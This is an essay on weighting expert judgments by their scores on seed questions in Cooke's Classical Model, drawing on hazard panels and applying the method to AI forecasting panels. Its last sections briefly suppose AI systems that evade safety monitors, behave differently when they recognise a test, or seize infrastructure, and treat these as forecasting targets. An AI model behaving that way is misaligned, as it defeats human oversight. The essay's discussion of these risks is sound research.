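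The tests also measure accuracy poorly, because a panel with ten seed questions has only two in each test set. If both true values fall inside the pool's 90% ranges, the pool's accuracy score is 0.94 when one value is above its median and the other below, but 0.36 when both are on the same side. Informativeness barely depends on the true values, so luck affects it much less. The studies are therefore quite strong evidence that performance weights give narrower ranges, but weaker evidence that those ranges contain the true value often enough. Narrower ranges may be worth that uncertainty to someone choosing between ordinary investments, but this is more doubtful for a coastal planner, who mainly needs a reliable upper limit.

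### Panels on rare hazards

Performance weights also outperformed equal weights less consistently on rare or poorly understood hazards. The table shows ten such panels from Colson and Cooke's 33, with topics from Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. The ratio is the held-out score of performance weights divided by that of equal weights, so a number below 1 means equal weights scored better.

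| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission of the virus XMRV through blood and tissue | 14 | 15 | 2.96 |
| Volcanic hazards on Tristan da Cunha | 18 | 17 | 2.57 |
| Human response to doses of bioterror agents | 12 | 12 | 2.01 |
| Earthquakes in Canterbury, New Zealand | 12 | 14 | 1.50 |
| Chronic wasting disease, additional factors | 10 | 13 | 1.20 |
| Tectonic hazards to nuclear waste in Japan | 21 | 16 | 1.18 |
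| Fissure eruptions in Iceland | 14 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Ice sheets | 10 | 11 | 0.88 |
| Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, Italy | 14 | 16 | 0.84 |
| Chronic wasting disease, deer to humans | 14 | 10 | 0.68 |

Performance weights won on six of these ten panels and on 20 of the other 23. If the subject made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. Sorting the panels differently would also change the counts. The pattern is therefore only a hint, but it doesn't support the idea that the good average result holds equally well for rare hazards.

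The ice-sheet panel in the table is probably the pilot that the organisers showed their experts in 2018, in which performance weights nearly halved the mean forecast. On the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights scored 0.62 and equal weights 0.25, but on held-out seed questions, performance weights scored 12% lower than equal weights.

For the 2018 panel, Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any specific set of weights. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of the panel's 16 seed questions as a training set. Eight experts received weight with at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the set. The published pool was steadier, as the drop-one-seed test showed, because the organisers had set a low fixed cutoff instead of optimising it.

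### From held-out seeds to targets

The held-out questions in all these tests are also seed questions. The same organisers wrote them, usually about the same period, and someone could find out every answer. A question about ice loss in 2200 may have the same author but shares none of the other features. If scores did not carry over even between seed questions, there would be no reason to expect them to carry over to target questions. Cross-validation could therefore have discredited the method, but it cannot show that scores carry over to target questions.

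Evidence from the few panels whose target questions were later answered is inconclusive. Results from the Dutch property panel favour performance weights, the American COVID-19 surveys found no significant gain from weighting by past accuracy, and the Montserrat record covers only pooled forecasts.

A decision maker who is unsure whether the seeds are relevant does not have to choose between the two pools. Suppose there is a probability r that the performance weights are right for the targets, and a probability 1 − r that the seed scores are no guide at all. Because the pool is a weighted average, expert i should then receive the weight

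$$v_i=r\,w_i+\frac{1-r}{n}$$

where w_i is the expert's performance weight and n is the number of experts. For 5 °C of warming by 2100, the 2018 ice-sheet panel's mean was 59 centimetres with performance weights and 86 with all 20 experts weighted equally. Someone who thought the seeds had an even chance of being relevant would use about 72. Even with r at 0.8, the twelve excluded experts would together get 12% of the weight, which could noticeably raise the upper limit if several of them expected a large rise. If organisers publish both pools, readers can choose their own r.

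### Are the differences between experts real?

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that weighting experts unequally would bring any significant benefit. They argue that a reliable and valid measure of substantive expertise is very hard to construct. Such a measure would give an expert much the same score on a second set of questions (reliability) and would test the expertise that the target questions require (validity).

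Defenders of the Classical Model have mostly answered the point about reliability. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested the "random expert hypothesis", that differences between experts' scores are due to chance. They created 1,000 scrambled versions of each of 44 panels. For every seed question, they randomly assigned the panel's real answers to imaginary experts, using each answer once. One imaginary expert might have Smith's answer to the first question and Jones's to the second. If the real differences were only chance, the real panels should look much like the scrambled ones.

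By chance alone, the real experts' average accuracy would have beaten 95% of the scrambled versions on about two panels, but it did so on 16. This is because scrambling mixes the answers of consistently good experts with worse ones, so fewer people get a high score. In the larger set of 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues found 20 such cases, where chance would produce two or three.

Chance from one question to the next therefore cannot explain the differences between experts on most panels. It may explain more on some, such as the Icelandic eruption panel, which had only eight seed questions. On that panel, the best real expert beat the best scrambled expert just 54% of the time.

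Equal weighting does not imply the random expert hypothesis, although Marti and colleagues argue that it does and that evidence against the hypothesis is therefore evidence against equal weighting. Someone can believe that experts differ and still prefer equal weights, because ten questions are too few to measure the differences well or because the differences may not apply to the target questions. In the panel on Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, the real experts had a higher average accuracy than 98% of the scrambled panels, so the differences between them were almost certainly real, yet equal weights did better on the held-out seeds.

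The test also cannot rule out everything that Marti and colleagues count as a random influence, such as an expert having a good day or being under stress at home. A tired expert is tired for the whole questionnaire, and scrambling breaks up that run of bad answers just as it breaks up the bad answers of someone who is always overconfident. To distinguish a bad day from lasting overconfidence, organisers would need to test the same people again on another day, with new questions.

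In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) added performance weights to the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer privately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. The weights could improve the pooled judgments in their case study, but they found that improvement wasn't guaranteed in advance. They think the main benefit of seed questions is to check the final pooled judgments, whichever weights are used, and they leave decision makers to judge whether this is worth the effort.

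### Seeds that share a cause

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, a paper from October 2026, raises a different objection. Choosing seeds for relevance can make them statistically dependent, because organisers often take them from the same measurement campaign as the targets, or ask about one quantity in several regions or years.

The paper simulates perfectly calibrated experts, of whom about 5% should score below 0.05. With the strongest dependence it tested, 14% did so on ten seeds, 39% on 30 seeds and 68% on 100. Adding seeds made the problem worse because the formula treated each one as fresh evidence. For the usual three quantiles, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ on the paper's underlying scale, the number of independent seeds they are worth is limited by

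$$N_{\text{eff}}<\frac{3.684}{\rho}$$

With a minimum correlation of 0.25, even a thousand seeds would be worth fewer than 15 independent ones.

The paper estimates that, in three real panels, the 21 seed questions on political violence were equivalent to only about 11 independent ones, the 18 on terrorism to about 13, and the 20 on oil markets to about 11. These estimates depend on how one models the dependence between seeds. For the political violence panel, they ranged from 8 to 15.

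The same problem affects cross-validation. When analysts split dependent seeds at random, the same unexpected event can affect both the training and test sets, so an expert who happened to lean the right way does well on both. The paper recommends putting all the seeds from a region or period in the same set. The scrambling test probably has this weakness too. If ten seeds come from one warm year, experts who generally guess high will do well on all ten and those who guess low will do badly, even if neither group is better at judging uncertainty. Scrambling mixes the two groups' answers, which makes the real experts' scores look more varied than chance would allow.

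Existing software includes a partial remedy. The paper shows that the "calibration power" used on Montserrat is the right first correction for dependence between seed questions, if the analyst sets it to match the strength of that dependence. The power of 0.33 in Aspinall's Montserrat example would be justified if the seeds were so closely related that every three gave only as much information as one.

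Correcting the scores did not improve the forecasts, however. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seeds, the corrected weights did about as well on new questions as the ordinary ones, or slightly worse. The ordinary score penalised every expert too heavily, but it still penalised the worst experts most. The cutoff made a larger difference. Weights without a cutoff did 14% to 19% better than equal weights, while weights with an optimised cutoff ranged from 6% better to 1% worse. This supports the organisers of the La Réunion and 2018 ice-sheet panels, who refused to rely on only two experts. But the simulated target questions came from the same process as the seeds, so the simulations assume that skill carries over and cannot test whether it does.

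### Panels without seeds

Some organisers avoid these problems by asking no seed questions. In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy needed to estimate the chance that magma would break into a proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The nearest young volcano had last erupted roughly 80,000 years ago. Ten earth scientists studied the evidence, attended workshops and field trips, and challenged one another's interpretations. The organisers then gave their estimates equal weight, which produced a mean of about 1.5 chances in 100 million per year. A second panel updated the estimate in 2008.

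The reasoning behind such panels appears in guidance on earthquake hazards that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1997. The guidance aims to represent the views of the whole informed scientific community. Cooke and Goossens point out that this aim can itself lead to unequal weights, since the guidance suggests that an outlier on a panel of five might properly count for 1/100 instead of 1/5. Under this approach, an expert's weight depends on how common their view is among scientists, which their score on seed questions doesn't measure.

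A regulator may have good reason to want this, since a licence based on the opinion of two high scorers is hard to defend in public. But a faithful picture of a community includes its shared mistakes. For example, a joint European and American project on nuclear accidents weighted experts equally so that different groups would have an equal say, but it also asked seed questions. One panel of eight estimated how fast radioactive particles settle on the ground. Thirteen of the 14 measured values were above the equal-weight pool's medians, and the pool scored 0.001 for accuracy, while the best expert scored 0.52. The measurements did not match the exact conditions in the target questions, but they were a clear warning that the group was guessing too low.

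In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first write down their own judgments, then compare them and explain their evidence. A facilitator then asks them to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. This lets the group give more influence to whoever has the best evidence on a particular target, which a single set of weights applied to every target cannot do. The discussion can also reveal that experts have misread a question, as happened on the ice-sheet and Kolumbo panels.

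Colson and Cooke warn that methods based on group interaction can fail to overcome bad group dynamics. A confident or senior expert may persuade the others without being right, and agreement doesn't show that the final range is wide enough. SHELF could in principle be combined with seed questions. The group could agree on a distribution for each of ten seeds, as it does for each target, and the organisers could score the group as if it were one expert. Cooke and Goossens have no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the pooled result is acceptably accurate, and the same standard could apply to a distribution reached by discussion.

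## What these panels suggest for calibrating experts on advanced AI

Officials want forecasts of unprecedented AI events, such as machines taking over scientific research or escaping human control. The specialists they consult disagree widely, so someone has to decide how much each opinion should count. Two projects from 2025 show how organisers usually handle this, and neither weights experts by their performance on seed questions.

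### How AI experts are scored now

The larger project is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three monthly surveys, with answers from 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Sixty "superforecasters", who had excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public also took part. One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) of unpublished mathematics problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% on it by 2030.

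LEAP scores its forecasts as the answers arrive and pays prizes for accuracy, but the scores do not affect the pooled forecast. The organisers weight the experts so that they resemble the people originally invited in age, gender, continent, education and affiliation. Effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, had ties to 28% of the respondents but only 14% of those invited, so these respondents count for less. This weighting hardly changed LEAP's results. The US nuclear regulator's guidance similarly aimed to represent a whole community.

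For most numerical questions, LEAP's experts give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. If x is the value an expert gives for the percentile q and y is the outcome, the penalty is

$$L_q(x,y)=\max\{\,q(y-x),\ (1-q)(x-y)\,\}$$

An expert whose 75th percentile for a test score is 30% gets a penalty of 7.5 if the outcome is 40%, and 37.5 if it is 80%. The Classical Model would count both outcomes only as values above that percentile. The size of the error is worth recording because AI progress can exceed forecasts by a wide margin.

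LEAP's percentiles (the 25th, 50th and 75th) would also make the Classical Model's accuracy test more reliable. As a rule of thumb, at least five true answers should be expected to fall in each interval. That requires 100 seed questions with the usual 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, but only 20 with quartiles. However, quartiles do not show whether an expert's extreme values are sensible, and the extremes matter most for a catastrophe.

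The second project is much smaller. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals attack small companies with ransomware. The experts answered in two rounds under the IDEA protocol, and the analysts then weighted them equally. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), mentions "simple calibration exercises", but only as preparation for the experts.

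Murray and colleagues measured each expert's "coherence to consensus" instead of testing them against known answers. This is the correlation between how wide an expert's ranges are and how far their best guesses are from the group average. Experts score well if they give wider ranges when they are further from the group. The nine experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8. But an expert can score well while sharing the group's mistakes, and Murray and colleagues accept that all nine might be far from the truth.

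LEAP may face the same problem with questions that nobody can answer by measurement. The organisers plan to handle these with the panel's own later estimates, or with scoring methods that compare forecasters with one another. Neither can replace a seed question, because neither would reveal an error the experts share.

People who work on AI risk know about this gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against ground truth "a key unresolved challenge". *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models in place of human experts, cites Cooke's performance weighting and the first ice-sheet panel as precedents.

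There is some indirect evidence on whether accurate forecasters see AI differently. Murphy and colleagues used earlier forecasts on 24 short-term questions, including the average US temperature in May 2025 and the price of Meta's shares, to divide 832 of LEAP's public participants into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. They then compared the two halves on 68 AI forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of these and more progress on 22%, with no clear difference on the rest. Questions about the weather and share prices are poor calibration questions for AI, so the result is weak evidence of how more and less accurate AI specialists would differ if they were tested in their own field.

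Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open, until more answers arrive around 2030, whether the most accurate forecasters also view the long-term dangers differently from the rest.

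### Practices worth borrowing

The 2018 ice-sheet panel divided each ice sheet's contribution into snowfall, melting and glacier flow. AI organisers can divide their targets in the same way, as the cyber project already does. Its ransomware model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it causes. Each part could have its own seeds. Cooke and Goossens recommend ten for a subfield, so the four parts would add 40 seeds to the 50 estimates each expert already had to make. Concentrating on the numbers of attackers and attacks and the damage would be more practical, because the experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, though this might have been a slip.

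AI researchers publish results for hundreds of tests and models, so little-known combinations of existing records are easy to find. But AI experts usually answer online, as LEAP's do, and may look up the answers or ask an AI system. Questions about results due within a few weeks avoid this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models had learned to predict text, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. In the weeks between, a panel could have asked outside experts to estimate Anthropic's figures.

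Organisers should publish all the seed questions after the session, as the Kolumbo and La Réunion panels did, so that critics can judge their relevance. The next panel will then need new questions. Organisers should also test the wording of the questions before the session. LEAP dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

### Six sample seeds

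Each of these proposed seed questions is modeled on one that a hazard panel used or, for the Icelandic glaciers, gave its experts as an example.

| Hazard seed | AI version | What it would test | What it would not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of volcanoes erupting per year in 2000–2010, given the figure for 1800–1810 (Kolumbo) | Incidents that a public database of AI failures recorded last year, given the figure for 2020 | Judgment of how fast recorded incidents grow | How much of the growth is due to better reporting |
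| Width of a gas cloud in the NAME computer model (Kolumbo) | Yearly losses that a cyber risk model predicts for a combination of inputs nobody has published | Extrapolation when several uncertain factors multiply | Whether the model is right |
| Reported US COVID-19 cases by the end of the week (disease modellers) | Best score on a fixed version of a benchmark eight weeks from now | Judgment of short-term progress, including surprise releases | Whether a higher score means more useful work |
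| Balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers in 2009/2010 (ice sheets) | Average gain in one year by nine small, freely downloadable models on an obscure test | How quickly improvements spread to minor systems | Sudden advances at the largest companies |
| Share of underwater sound episodes at Kick 'em Jenny with visible signs of an eruption (Kolumbo) | Share of rule-breaking runs in an unpublished safety test in which an automatic monitor raised an alarm | How often a warning system misses something | How a model behaves when it knows nobody is testing it |
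| Ratio of predicted to measured water levels about 2 metres above the baseline (Dutch flood defences) | Ratio of actual to predicted progress over one year, for a published set of forecasts | How far to trust forecasts of AI trends | Whether the errors grow over a decade |

The last row already has a real example. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted how AI would progress from 2025 through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the original grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. By July 2026, preliminary figures also suggested about 75%. A seed question would therefore have to specify both the method and the date, since changing either could move the answer outside an expert's range.

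Some of the proposed seeds are much closer than others to a likely target question. The benchmark question is a domain prediction seed for a panel forecasting the same benchmark in 2028, but only an adjacent seed for a panel forecasting when AI will replace human researchers. The question about alarms is even further from a question about the chance that humans lose control of AI, though it concerns a safeguard meant to prevent that.

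### How AI differs from ice and magma

The physical laws that govern melting ice and rising magma do not change. But AI progress depends on how much companies invest, what governments allow and how much AI itself contributes to research, all of which can change within a year.

Organisers can partly remove investment and policy from the question by specifying them in advance, as the 2018 ice-sheet panel did with the amount of warming. An AI panel could ask experts to forecast the best AI score on a test in 2028 if spending on computing doubles and no government limits training. This would separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about politics. However, organisers could score the forecast only if those conditions came true. The COVID-19 modellers had this problem when they forecast cases in Georgia under two policies.

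Forecasts of AI can also change what happens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to slow down at agreed limits. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. If companies adopted the proposal, experts forecasting loss would have to predict what the companies would permit as well as what they could build. People also react to forecasts of an epidemic, so the COVID-19 surveys are probably a better guide for AI panels in this respect than the ice-sheet studies.

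AI's contribution to research is the hardest of the three to deal with. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. Davidson thinks AI is already speeding up AI research more than expected, but is less sure that the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating. Short-term seeds would barely reveal which experts are right about this. Suppose that one expert expects an index of AI ability to rise by a steady 10 points a year, while another expects the same starting pace to double every year. After t years they expect rises of

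$$10t \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10}{\ln 2}\,(2^t-1)$$

After three months the two forecasts are 2.5 and 2.7 points, and almost any sensible range would cover both. After three years they are 30 and 101 points. If the organisers told the two experts the current pace before each three-month seed question, the experts could get identical scores on a year's worth of these questions and still give forecasts for the target that differ more than threefold.

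LEAP's fourth survey asked about AI's role in AI research, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Companies own much of the data that could supply seeds on this subject. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A panel could use such figures as seeds if a company agreed to release them after the experts had answered. Panel members who work for that company would have to skip those questions, as some LEAP members already do when they have inside information.

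### Sudden changes in the trend

Two recent changes show how badly wrong a forecast based on an old trend can be. The first was in mathematics, where the best FrontierMath score was 19% when LEAP began in mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 40% for the end of that year and 94% for September 2026. LEAP's median expert had expected 75% by 2030.

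A percentage score can jump even if ability grows steadily, because a small improvement may bring many problems of similar difficulty within reach. This probably doesn't fully explain the jump here, because the ratio of solved to unsolved problems nearly tripled in about six months, then grew more than twentyfold in the next nine. At the earlier pace, it would have grown about fivefold in those nine months.

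The second change was in pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An expert who extended the old trend for nine months would have expected a fall of about 0.017, but the new rate gives 0.117. Experts would have scored well on seed questions from 2022 to 2025 by giving narrow ranges around the old trend, but such ranges would have missed the 2026 values.

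That makes old seeds misleading if they all come from a period of steady progress. But seeds from after the change are not necessarily better, because their relevance depends on why the trend changed. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, progress may slow again once the company has caught up, and experts who learned to expect the new pace would then forecast too much progress. If AI's own research caused the acceleration, forecasts for 2028 based on the new pace may be too low.

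Loss is also only one measure of ability. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The trends in other measures changed at other times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that an index combining many tests had started to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. On three of four measures, the best description was one straight line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and another for older models.

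The choice of company matters too. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Seed questions from just one company would test experts on a period of either change or steady progress, depending on the company and the year.

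A better set of seed questions would include both trends that changed and trends that continued. Each question could show experts the data up to a certain date, just before any known change, and have them predict what came next. An expert who always predicted acceleration would do badly, as would one who never allowed for it. These questions would test whether experts leave enough room for surprises, but not whether they would recognise the next change, because nobody knows what will cause it.

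Seeds from the past 18 months also share a cause. Todd lists five quantities that most forecasters, or at least the superforecasters, underestimated: FrontierMath scores, scores on a programming test, the length of task AI can complete reliably, AI's share of work tasks and AI companies' revenue. Suppose these were seeds, and two experts' 90% ranges contained all five outcomes. If every outcome was above the first expert's median, the Classical Model gives that expert an accuracy score of 0.05. The second expert, who was more optimistic and had three outcomes above the medians and two below, scores 0.74. If both were equally informative, the second would get 16 times the weight, although the five outcomes may reflect a single surprise. By the formula for dependent seeds in the previous section, if every pair of seeds had a correlation of at least 0.5, even 100 of them would count as fewer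 than eight independent ones.

### Three targets and the seeds nearest to them

The first target is the date when AI reaches some level of ability, such as doing everything a leading AI researcher does. The closest seed questions are about benchmark scores due within months. To estimate the date from these scores, an expert has to judge whether the scores will keep rising, whether AI that passes tests can also make discoveries, and whether success in one field carries over to others.

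Mathematics gives some evidence that this chain can hold further than experts expected. Todd recounts that in a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, and nine in ten experts put the chance below about 45%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. That forecast was low partly because FrontierMath scores rose faster than Todd expected, and partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores were apparently more relevant to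 forecasts of discoveries than many experts thought.

People and computers can check a proof, so mathematics is easier to test and train AI on than most work. Nobody can check in the same way whether a research manager chose the best project. Calibration questions about benchmarks are probably much less relevant to forecasts about that kind of work, so a panel should ask separately about abilities that have automatic tests and those that do not.

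The second target is how often some kind of incident will happen, such as ransomware attacks in which criminals lock a company's files and also threaten to publish them. This target has good seed questions because security companies count such attacks and could supply next quarter's figure. One of the models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts a large rise in the number of these attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice.

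Calibrating experts is harder when officials ask how many attacks AI caused. The methodology paper acknowledges that AI's abilities and the number of attacks are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to connect the two. An expert could predict every quarterly count correctly and still be wrong about AI's share, just as a COVID-19 modeller could predict reported cases and be wrong about infections. Experiments could help partly by measuring how much AI helps people with particular tasks. The methodology paper's researchers hope to register predictions of such results in advance, which would make them good prediction seeds.

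The third target is the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, and few seed questions are available for it. Researchers can count how often a model breaks rules in a test and how often a monitor notices, but they can't measure how often a model that recognises a test would behave differently elsewhere. Nor can they observe what would happen if AI systems became much more capable than the people overseeing them. There are no smaller cases of permanent loss of control to base seed questions on.

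Dividing this target into steps shows where the uncertainty is but does not remove it. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that a dangerous system evades its monitors, a 20% chance that it then gains control of important infrastructure, and a 10% chance that humans never recover control. The combined chance is 1%. Even if seed questions gave good reason to trust the first number, one expert could put the last at 1% and another at 90%. The combined chance would then range from 0.1% to 9%, and the seed questions would give no reason to prefer either expert's estimate.

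The formula in the previous section for mixing performance weights with equal weights can allow for these differences. Suppose a panel has 20 experts, one of whom has a performance weight of 40%. An organiser might put the probability that the seeds are relevant at 0.7 for a benchmark score two years away, 0.3 for the number of incidents that AI causes and 0.05 for loss of control. The expert's weight would then be about 30% for the first target, 16% for the second and 7% for the third, compared with 5% under equal weights. These probabilities are rough judgments, but giving the expert 40% on every target would imply that the seeds were certainly relevant to all three.

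### Whether to weight AI experts by their scores

The best argument for scoring AI experts is that the alternatives have not worked well. LEAP recruited highly cited researchers and people from a magazine's list of the most influential figures in AI, and most of them underestimated progress in mathematics. One panellist dismissed optimistic predictions about the Millennium problems as coming from company spokespeople with vested interests. In Todd's informal comparison, however, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups expected slower progress than occurred. Discounting people with something to sell would therefore have made the forecasts worse, even though the suspicion was reasonable. Scores on seed questions let organisers judge forecasters by their results instead of their motives.

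AI panels also have an advantage over panels on ice sheets and volcanoes because relevant answers arrive quickly. LEAP asks five or six questions a month. Many concern 2030 or later, but a panel that included two questions a month with answers due within six months would have 24 scored seeds after about 18 months. No hazard panel that used the Classical Model had that many prediction seeds.

The argument for equal weights is that scores from 2025 and 2026 would mostly identify people who expected rapid progress. They may have understood the technology best, or they may just be optimists who would have been wrong in a slower period. If companies agree to limit progress, or investment falls, the same people could score worst. Giving them most of the weight would also look to the public as if the organisers had chosen the panel's conclusion, particularly if the highest scorers worked for AI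 companies.

Organisers can use calibration scores without letting them decide everything. The 2026 paper *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* distinguishes a valid measure of calibration from the best rule for setting weights, and AI organisers can do the same. They could publish every expert's score without names, remove only the wildly overconfident experts, and keep the remaining weights fairly even. For questions about when AI will reach a capability or how many incidents will occur, they could show the performance-weighted forecast beside the equal-weight one. For loss of control, the better choice for now is to weight experts equally and report the full range of answers with the experts' reasons.

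LEAP could test whether heavier weighting is justified. Its organisers have the individual forecasts, so they could set weights using questions that resolve by the end of 2026, then compare the weighted and equal-weight pools on questions about 2027. They should also test across subjects, for instance by weighting forecasts of jobs according to scores on mathematics. This would show whether accuracy carries over when both the year and the subject change, whereas ordinary cross-validation would use questions affected by the same surprise both to set the weights and to test them.
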